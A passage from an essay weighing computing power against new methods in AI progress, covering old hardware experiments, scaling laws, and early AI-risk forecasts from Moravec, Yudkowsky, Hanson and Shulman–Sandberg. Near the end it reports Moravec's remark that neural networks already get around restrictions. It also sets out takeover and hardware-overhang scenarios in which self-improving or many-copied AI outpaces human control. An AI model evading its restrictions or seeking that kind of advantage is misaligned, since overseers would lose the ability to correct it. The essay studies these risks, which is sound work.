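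The faster computer did not improve accuracy by itself, but it let Karpathy run experiments quickly. He then added modern techniques step by step. A newer way of scoring the network's answers made no clear difference, but a newer rule for adjusting the connections reduced the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel reduced them to 43, and dropout, together with the non-linearity used in AlexNet, reduced them to 32. Judging by the number of passes through the data, this series would have taken about four weeks on the Sun and took about a quarter of an hour on the laptop, not counting anything he tried without success.

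Modern ideas removed about 60% of the errors with the same network and data. The final version needed almost four times as much training, but this would still have taken only about twelve days in 1989. The most useful change, shifting the images, takes a few lines of code. This is the best evidence in these experiments for McCarthy's view that researchers were not getting what they could out of their machines.

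More data also reduced the mistakes. With 50,000 training images, they fell from 82 to 54 using the 1989 method, and to 24 when the modern techniques were added. Karpathy notes that the extra data would not have slowed the finished reader. Training, however, would have taken three months on the Sun workstation, because his 100 passes through the 50,000 images required 30 times the work of the original run.

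After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer that used about as much computation as the 1989 network couldn't match it. The new non-linearity had made AlexNet's training several times faster, but here it made little difference without dropout. Other recent inventions mainly keep very large networks stable during training, so they do little for one this small. Karpathy thought that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Researchers at the time would also have had trouble discovering such ideas, because the ideas barely improved the networks that computers could then train.

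### Chess programs at the wrong speed

Chess is a much better case for running new methods on old machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, but it only simulated that speed. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 reached grandmaster level in 2009 on a real 528 MHz mobile phone. New programs have a smaller advantage at the speeds of late-1980s desktop computers, though, because those speeds are too slow for any method to do very much.

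*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by the same author, reports the reverse of the Stockfish experiment. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish on the same modern computer and lost every one. Modern hardware did not make the old program competitive, but the result was too one-sided to measure the gap in strength.

In a comparison of two versions of Stockfish, the 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the 2021 version. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Better programming was therefore worth five doublings and better hardware three. The post that reported the comparison attributes 30 to 50% of the improvement to hardware. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, and the balance could be different at tournament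 speed.

These experiments measure the computing power a program needs to play, but developing the program takes far more. Stockfish's developers test new versions by having them play old ones, and it takes thousands of games to detect a small improvement. A desktop computer of 1994 could probably have run Stockfish at world-champion level, but developing the program on it would have been extremely slow because it could have played only a few games a day at tournament speed.

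The same distinction is even sharper for programs that learn. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, has an estimated rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s. Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with half the compute. But the estimate excludes the compute used to train Leela's network on modern hardware.

### A transformer trained on a PDP-11

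In *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll trained a single-layer transformer with 1,216 adjustable numbers on a real 1970s minicomputer, a PDP-11/34A with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits, which is harder than it sounds because it must move each digit according to its position alone. After five and a half minutes of training, it reversed every sequence correctly.

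An earlier version of the program, written in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours. Hand-picked learning rates for the different parts of the network cut this to two and a half hours. Rewriting the program in assembly language, with integer arithmetic and lookup tables in place of slow functions, provided most of the remaining speed-up. Overall, the program became about seventy times faster on the same machine.

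Anyone who had thought of attention in the 1970s could therefore have tested it during a lunch break. It is much less clear that they would have seen the point, since an ordinary program reverses eight digits instantly and nothing about this network suggests that a larger one could translate or write. dbrll also knew from the start that the design would work, and checked the arithmetic on a modern computer before writing the final version.

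### The wrong kind of computer

Moravec's "raw power" is a single number, so computers of the same speed count as equal. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of computer has mattered too. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example of a good idea that lost. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processor suits this work because it can do many of the multiplications at once. An ordinary processor carries out only a few instructions at a time and fetches its data through a narrow channel to memory, so it is often idle. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another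 group did the same job with two cores and four graphics processors.

Hooker thinks software had a similar effect. Lisp and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Even so, LeCun's 1989 network ran on a Lisp-based simulator that he and Léon Bottou had built.

The experiments with graphics cards give some idea of how much the kind of machine mattered. The fortyfold advantage that Cireşan and colleagues measured equals a little over five doublings, or about eight years of progress at one doubling every eighteen months. That is a long delay, but much shorter than the one implied by Moravec's millionfold gap, which equals about twenty doublings. Hooker's statement that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors is too strong, because by 2010 it was possible in six months.

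Hardware suited to neural networks also had to be fast enough. Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* notes that companies and laboratories had built special hardware for neural networks by the 1990s, but it was too weak for large ones. When Karpathy tried the 1989 network on an A100, one of the fastest AI processors of 2022, it trained more slowly than on his laptop. Because the network was so small and processed only one image at a time, most of the chip was idle. Parallel hardware might therefore have helped the tiny networks of the 1980s less than Hooker's argument implies.

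Hooker and Moravec agree that poor tools make good ideas look like failures. Moravec had himself encountered a computer with an unsuitable design, the Connection Machine. But he argues that waiting solves the problem, because general-purpose computers eventually become fast enough for everything. Hooker argues that faster computers of one kind can put ideas that need another kind at a greater disadvantage, because competing ideas pull further ahead.

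Symbolic AI is a difficult case for Sara Hooker's argument. "The Hardware Lottery" suggests that symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it suited the machines and programming languages of the time. That fit brought it money and attention, and in the 1980s it even had its own computers, the Lisp machines, but it still failed to produce vision or common sense.

Hooker admits that it is hard to find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her modern example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from any angle. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips, which may or may not be why they failed to catch on. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps. Text diffusion is a weaker example because most of its models are themselves transformers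 and run on the same AI chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can shape hardware as well as adapt to it, for example by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which helps create a market for them. Chip companies now design for neural networks on a huge scale, but researchers in the 1980s had no such market to offer. A new chip costs tens of millions of dollars to develop, and sales to video game players eventually paid for the graphics chips that neural networks needed.

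### A laboratory in 1976 or 1990

Suppose that an AI laboratory in 1976 had known every method in use today and had sole use of the fastest computer in the world. The Cray-1 of that year could perform around 10⁸ FLOP per second, and the fastest machines of 1990 around 10¹⁰. At those speeds, training would have taken roughly this long:

| System | Training cost in FLOP | 1976 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
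| Karpathy's improved digit reader, with the original amount of data | 2 × 10¹¹ | 40 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Best digit network of Cireşan and colleagues | At least 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 years | 1 week |
| AlexNet | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 200 years | 2 years |
| Smaller 2017 transformer | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000 years | 10 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume the program keeps the machine fully occupied. LeCun's workstation executed about 40 instructions for every FLOP of training. Even so, the 1976 laboratory could have built an excellent reader of handwritten digits more than a decade early, but not AlexNet. In 1990, training AlexNet would still have required two years of supercomputer time and about 240 gigabytes of photographs that nobody had collected.

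Language would have been harder. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a year on the 1976 machine is enough to train a model with 5 million parameters on 100 million tokens of text. Typists could have entered that much text in about eleven person-years. Memory would have been the tighter limit. dbrll's program uses about eight bytes per parameter, so this model would need 40 megabytes, and a Cray-1 had at most eight megabytes. A year on the 1990 machine is enough for 50 million parameters and a billion tokens. A model of that size would probably write grammatical sentences but soon drift off topic. It would not be a thinking machine, but it would have been very welcome to IBM's speech and translation groups.

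A 1976 laboratory running Stockfish 8 on a Cray-1 might have beaten every human chess player. The Cray-1 ran ordinary instructions at roughly 80 MIPS, which is slightly more than Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level, and extra memory adds only a few rating points. The conversion between old and new processor speeds is rough, but David Levy would very likely have lost his 1968 bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years.

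The laboratory of 1990 could also have run much larger models than it could train. A language model with a billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte at one byte per parameter, which would have fit in the memory of the largest supercomputers of the time. It needs about 2 billion FLOP to produce each token, so a computer running at 10¹⁰ FLOP per second could produce five tokens a second. Models of this size can now hold a simple conversation and write short programs. Training one on a trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards, would have taken the same computer about 19,000 years.

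## Whether deep learning's dependence on scale vindicates Moravec

The training run that would have taken a 1990 supercomputer 19,000 years is now a minor job, and the largest runs of 2026 use more than 100,000 times as much compute. Researchers can therefore test Moravec's fourth premise, that results follow as computing power becomes available.

### Training compute from the perceptron to 2026

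In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron machine learned to tell simple shapes apart by adjusting 512 connections to each of its outputs. If each connection took six operations per example, training one output on a thousand examples would take about 3 million operations.

| System | Year | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one output | Late 1950s | About 3 × 10⁶ |
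| LeCun's postcode reader | 1989 | About 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Smaller 2017 transformer | 2017 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Largest language models | 2026 | Roughly 10²⁷ |

The perceptron's figure is very rough, because the number of examples is a guess. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Its total assumes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The last figure comes from a growth rate in *Trends in AI*, a collection of AI statistics from the research group Epoch AI. The training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so the table rounds the result down.

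Between 1989 and 2012 the compute in this table doubled about once a year, roughly as fast as computing got cheaper by Moravec's figures. From 2012 to 2026 it doubled every five or six months, much faster than chips improved, because companies spent more money. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. With a fixed budget, six years of 49% growth would have multiplied training compute by about 11 instead of 10,000.

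This is the opposite of what happened before 1990, when AI researchers used cheaper computing almost entirely to reduce spending rather than to get more computing power. It also differs from Moravec's later forecasts, which were based on when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough.

### What a scaling law predicts

Language models improve with compute in a remarkably regular way. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results of several hundred training runs:

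*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers chose to fit the results. Training costs about 6*ND* FLOP, so for any amount of compute *C* there is a best division between a larger model and more text. With that division the formula becomes

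*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

Hoffmann's team found exponents of about 0.34 and 0.28, which make γ about 0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got an exponent of 0.093 using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, so a tenfold increase removed only 19% in their experiments. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute with an exponent of 0.154 and 1,700 times with an exponent of 0.093.

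These curves are good evidence for Moravec's premise. Nobody in 1985 could have predicted how much a computer ten times faster would improve an expert system, and it probably wouldn't have improved it at all. However, each curve describes one method that has enough text to learn from, and it predicts only the loss, not which tasks a model with that loss can do.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, drew a general moral from seventy years of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument has roughly three premises:

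1. The price of computing falls exponentially, so researchers will soon have far more compute than they have now.
2. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as they get more compute.
3. Building in what people know about a subject helps at first, but the gains level off, and the work distracts researchers from general methods.

He concluded that general methods win in the long run, and that researchers should build programs that can discover things for themselves.

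In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie reads the lesson as a restatement of what Moravec had been arguing since 1976. He calls Moravec's 1998 remark that AI improves "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware" one of the most consequential sentences in the literature. He expects the pattern to continue because so much new hardware is coming. He also cites tests by the research organisation METR, in which the best model of early 2024 had even odds of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about five minutes. By late 2025, the best model had even odds on tasks that take nearly five hours.

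Sutton's second premise is too broad. Resolution was about as general as a search method can be, but faster computers hardly helped it. Stockfish 8 is also a counterexample to Albanie's summary that scaled-up search and learning beat hand-engineered cleverness every time. Its handwritten rules let it match Kasparov's rating with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's compute. Even AlexNet had some human knowledge built in, since its convolutional design relies on the assumption that the same feature can appear anywhere in a picture.

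Sutton's lesson is advice about which methods to work on, whereas Moravec was explaining why the field was stuck. A researcher who took Sutton's advice in 1976 would still have had to invent a learning method that could make good use of more compute.

### Putting a number on better methods

Researchers measure the value of a better method by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach a certain loss and a new method needs only *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. A gain of 10 is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

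In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI analysed hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period. Better methods therefore provided 4.3 of the 11.3 orders of magnitude of progress, or nearly two fifths.

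That division is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's statistical model assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Correcting for this could make the estimated yearly growth as much as nine times slower.

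The highest estimates of yearly efficiency gains also look odd when compared with the models' designs. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes improvements in data, is about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two have fairly similar designs.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the separate inventions behind Ho's figure. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

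For improvements that could not be tested, published estimates give a factor of about 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Including these raises the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether any of the gains grew with compute. A modern transformer and one without several of the main improvements since 2017 benefited equally from extra compute. The LSTM benefited less. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%. It needed 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.2%.

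The scaling formula explains why the gap widens. If the LSTM's loss above the floor is proportional to *C*^−*a* and the transformer's to *C*^−*b*, with *b* larger than *a*, then the compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). If *a* were two thirds of *b*, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the gain ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that size, switching from LSTM to transformer yields a gain of 352 times. Dividing compute better between parameters and text multiplies that by 3.7. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into larger models, but Hoffmann's team found two years later that the amount of text should grow just as fast. Everything else adds only a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and on a logarithmic scale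 88% of it comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes the trend holds for about five more orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000, partly because it extended the trend to 10²³ FLOP. The comparison may also understate what LSTMs can do, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers efficiently and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

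### Ideas that pay only on fast machines

If the trend is even roughly right, nobody can divide progress neatly between compute and ideas, because the value of an idea depends on how much compute is available to use with it. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The methods seem to improve by 63% a year when the models are compared with an LSTM, but the gain stays at a factor of two when the same models are compared with an ordinary transformer.

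This weakens the claim that early AI failed for lack of ideas. If the trend also holds at smaller amounts of compute, a transformer trained for a year on a 1 MIPS computer would have at most about a twofold advantage over an LSTM. Someone who had thought of both designs in 1976 would have had little reason to prefer the transformer, as Karpathy's unsuccessful miniature transformer also suggests.

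Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could perform worse than a rival in small experiments but better in large ones. Banko and Brill's methods similarly changed rank when trained on more text.

Other ideas, such as the simple techniques that Karpathy added to the 1989 network, would have helped early researchers a great deal. Most of the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments gave about the same benefit at every size they tested. But the inventions that mattered most to modern AI seem to be ones that could not have helped on early researchers' machines.

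### Better data and smaller models

The best evidence against giving compute most of the credit comes from models that improved without more of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for the same score fell two- to fivefold a year. Methods whose benefits depend on scale can't easily explain the gap between the two models, because both are transformers trained with about the same compute.

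Better data probably explains much of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the resulting models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so better text helped old designs too.

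Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, since it often means whatever progress remains after subtracting the growth in compute. On that view, part of Ho's 22,000-fold gain supports the explanation that early AI lacked data rather than ideas.

Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by keeping calculations stable and preventing hardware from running out of memory. Such inventions may produce no measurable gain in a small experiment. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text too.

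Small models often depend on large ones, too. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the answers of a bigger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. A distilled model shows that its abilities need less compute than people thought, but not that anyone could have produced them without first using a great deal of compute.

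### Compute at run time and the gains of 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This uses more compute for each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Chess programs had always used compute this way, by searching for longer before each move.

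Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capabilities. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This speedup came from a new method. Faster growth in training compute does not explain it, because training compute had been growing fivefold a year since 2020.

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to write out every attempt, including the failures. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only by training that base further and using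 more compute for reinforcement learning.

People close to the laboratories describe the balance differently. Patel and Han also credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains in the two years before September 2026. Ilya Sutskever, an AlexNet co-author and OpenAI's former chief scientist, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected research to lead again from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). SemiAnalysis expected laboratories to keep increasing their compute for reinforcement learning while improving the earlier stage of training.

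Reinforcement learning is evidence both for and against Moravec's premise. Laboratories needed a new way to turn compute into ability, which counts against the premise, but they then got better results by giving that method more compute, which supports it.

### Moravec's own verdict

After avoiding interviews for years, Moravec agreed to one with a journalist from *New York* magazine, who visited him in 2026. Gwern (2026), an essayist who had also wanted to interview him, dates the agreement to April. In the fullest account, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication Huxiu, Moravec, then 77 and retired, said that AI was broadly on schedule and that the rest would not take long. But Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, reports that he found progress faster than expected.

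In Huxiu's account, Moravec made an important mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules, each with particular abilities and rules about what it might do. Modern networks develop their abilities from data, and people rarely specify them. Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take the idea seriously. He thought that imitating the brain's wiring without understanding it was like building a bamboo control tower and expecting aeroplanes to land. He was surprised that a neural network could pass for human in conversation so soon.

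Moravec's mistake matters for the argument because he had claimed to know roughly how more computing power would produce intelligence, and his prediction about compute came true through a method he had dismissed. That could mean that enough compute lets researchers find some method that works. His success could also have been partly luck, which is how Moravec himself explained it.

The change in method also affects control. Moravec once assumed that people would program a machine's motives in detail. He now doubts that restrictions on neural networks will work well, because the networks already get around them.

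### How strong a claim the record supports

The weakest version of Moravec's claim, that AI needed far more computing power, has very good support. Every system that writes, converses and programs well has taken a huge amount of compute to train, and small distilled models usually depend on larger ones. Somebody may still find a way to train such a system with little compute, but nobody found one in half a century of work on weak machines.

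The claim that compute sets the pace also fits progress after 2012 well, but Moravec tied that pace to the falling price of an ordinary researcher's computer. The recent pace has depended much more on how much a few companies were willing to spend on the largest training runs. It has also depended on methods, since the index of capabilities began to rise faster after reasoning models arrived.

The evidence is against the strongest claim, that compute and ordinary effort are enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods of 2012 would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute as those of 2023 to get the same result. A laboratory that spent 1.3 × 10²² FLOP training an LSTM in 2023 would therefore have got a model no better than modern methods could produce with 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The smaller 2017 transformer took about that much to train, so the laboratory would have lost most of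 the benefit of six years' growth in compute.

Brain-equivalent compute did not produce human-level ability either. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about three times as many operations as Moravec's brain-equivalent computer would perform in 32 years. GPT-3 could write fluently, but it often failed at simple reasoning. The much more capable models of 2026 have used thousands of times as much compute as GPT-3, along with better data and new kinds of training.

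Robots have lagged further behind their hardware. Moravec told his interviewer that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s. Cheap phone processors had reached 1,000 MIPS, enough for his own mapping program, more than a decade before his vacuum cleaner satisfied him.

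## Computing power against insight in early thinking about AI risk

If AI improves as fast as computers get cheaper, the date when machines will match people can be estimated by extrapolating the price of computing. Moravec published such an estimate in 1988, and many of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI either built on it or attacked it. They disagreed about when such machines would arrive and whether there would be any warning.

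### Forecasts from the price of computing

For *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years. According to Huxiu, his series began with clerks using pen and paper and ended with silicon chips. He estimated the human brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and on a logarithmic chart the curve reached that figure about forty years in the future. He extended the curve past that point. He reasoned that since people can design AI, a machine with human ability could design better ones, and its successors would take over the economy and eventually replace humanity.

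He didn't consider this a catastrophe. He told his 2026 interviewer about a debate in Germany with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought such plans amounted to genocide. Moravec's reaction was that no species lasts forever. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he said that people could steer the machines' evolution to make supporting us their most basic motive. But he thought competition between companies and countries made that evolution practically impossible to stop.

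The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines smarter than people take over technical progress. He based his dates for it largely on the steady improvement of hardware. *Technological singularity*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that he would have been surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yet in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) Vinge warned that its arrival might be "a great surprise". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose charts of computing power draw heavily on Moravec's, expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

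The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it could well arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a low estimate of the brain's power. For a high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷.

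The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings below the low estimate and sixteen below the high one. Assuming speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines.

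Bostrom knew somebody would also have to write the software. He expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, of which there might be only two or three, and to give a network a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. His hardware dates were good, since Fugaku passed his high figure by 2020, but he judged methods less well. He thought backpropagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, and it now trains vastly larger networks.

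### A self-improving program or a copied brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with AI risk, started from the design of the program. He based his conclusions in *Singularity Analysis*, one of his early web pages, on a particular "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own code. He had described its design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. On this approach, the important date is the day somebody works out how to write the program, and nobody can read that date off a chart of computer prices. Nobody had built the seed AI, however, so his conclusions depended on an untested design.

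In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist by then, on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky argued that one project might find the right insights and produce an AI that improved itself from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours. One of his arguments, drawn from evolution, was that a few improvements in design could have enormous effects, because a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people can do far more. The same comparison could support Moravec, because the larger brain also has more computing power.

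Hanson's position doesn't fit either camp. He made four main claims:

- The first machines with general human ability would more likely be emulations, computer copies of particular scanned brains, than programs somebody had designed.
- Their arrival could speed up growth until the world economy doubled every few weeks or months.
- No single project was likely to outgrow the rest of the world, because progress comes from many small improvements that firms buy, sell and copy.
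- For designed AI, a large stock of knowledge matters more than a clever architecture, which is why he admired Cyc.

Hanson expected an enormous change but denied that one laboratory would control it. Emulation needs detailed scans and good models of brain cells as well as fast computers, and any of the three could arrive last. It doesn't need a theory of intelligence. The last claim continues his 1998 objection to Moravec that many fields of AI lacked knowledge more than speed.

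### Warning, regulation and spare hardware

These positions lead to different safety policies. If computing power determines how fast AI advances, governments can monitor and restrict that power. Open Philanthropy observed in 2016 that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of computer will provide it. Chips also come from a small number of factories, and a large training run needs a building full of them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

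Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that several authors already wanted regulation to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Regulation is much harder if progress depends on a missing idea. An inspector can count chips but can't tell which researcher is about to have the idea, and once someone publishes it, every laboratory can use it. Better methods also weaken limits on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after five years a model trained with 4 × 10²² FLOP can do what once took 10²⁵, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ no longer covers it.

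The worst case for safety is a hardware overhang, in which far more compute exists than advanced AI would need, so a new idea could lead to advanced AI at once. In 1998, during Hanson's exchange with Moravec, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen came close to saying that an overhang already existed. He guessed that 256 programmable chips at $20 each would give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue for tasks other than chess. If so, he wrote, human-level AI was "merely" a matter of programming. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue had only a thirtieth of the brain's power, but his estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by that much.

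Salamon (2011), who also worked at the Singularity Institute, gave a clearer version. She thought most AI researchers suspected that software was what held AI back. If so, by the time somebody writes that software, there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed. Software is also easy to copy, so there could quickly be thousands of copies of the first successful AI.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

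In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into an argument about timing. They began with a claim they found in Moravec, Vinge and others that cheap hardware will exceed the brain's power within several decades, that somebody will probably write the software within twenty years of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. They doubted the step about software.

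Sandberg summarised their reasons in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people can do in ten years, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

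The rest of the argument has four steps.

1. Extra hardware makes a finished AI more effective, because it can think faster or run as more copies.
2. If hardware is the limit, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as a large enough computer exists. It will use nearly all the compute its makers can afford, so they can add copies only as fast as they get more hardware.
3. If software is the limit, computers will go on improving long after they are powerful enough. Whoever finds the missing idea can then run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately.
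4. An early transition should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one very sudden.

If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months and the software for human-level AI arrives fifteen years after the hardware, it doubles ten times in between. The money that would have paid for one human-level AI at the start would then pay for about a thousand. Sandberg thought it hard to argue consistently for a transition that is both late and smooth. On this view, the people who most doubt that AI will come soon should expect the least warning when it does.

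He worried that a sudden transition would catch most societies unprepared, give a large advantage to whoever moved first and tempt them to neglect safety. But he had trouble finding a remedy. Few people will pay to maintain defences against something they consider unlikely, and nobody would want to slow the improvement of chips. He thought it might help to speed up brain emulation, so that a transition limited by hardware came first. That could also fail if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, because hardware would then pile up in the same way.

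The second step looks wrong for AI that learns. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so a laboratory that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in three months could use the same chips to produce 30 trillion in the next three. That is nearly 4 million tokens a second, enough for about 77,000 copies of the model each producing 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at producing text than at training. Even so, a laboratory that put everything it had into training would have a large overhang when it finished, whether hardware or software had been the limit.

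### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her model accounts for the computation needed for training, which Moravec had left out.

1. Take an estimate of the brain's speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
2. Use biology to suggest how much compute training might take. A brain running at that speed for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the lowest estimate. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is the work done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history.
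3. Between these extremes, estimate the cost of training a neural network that runs about as fast as a brain. This depends on how many examples the network needs and how long it must act before it learns whether it did well.
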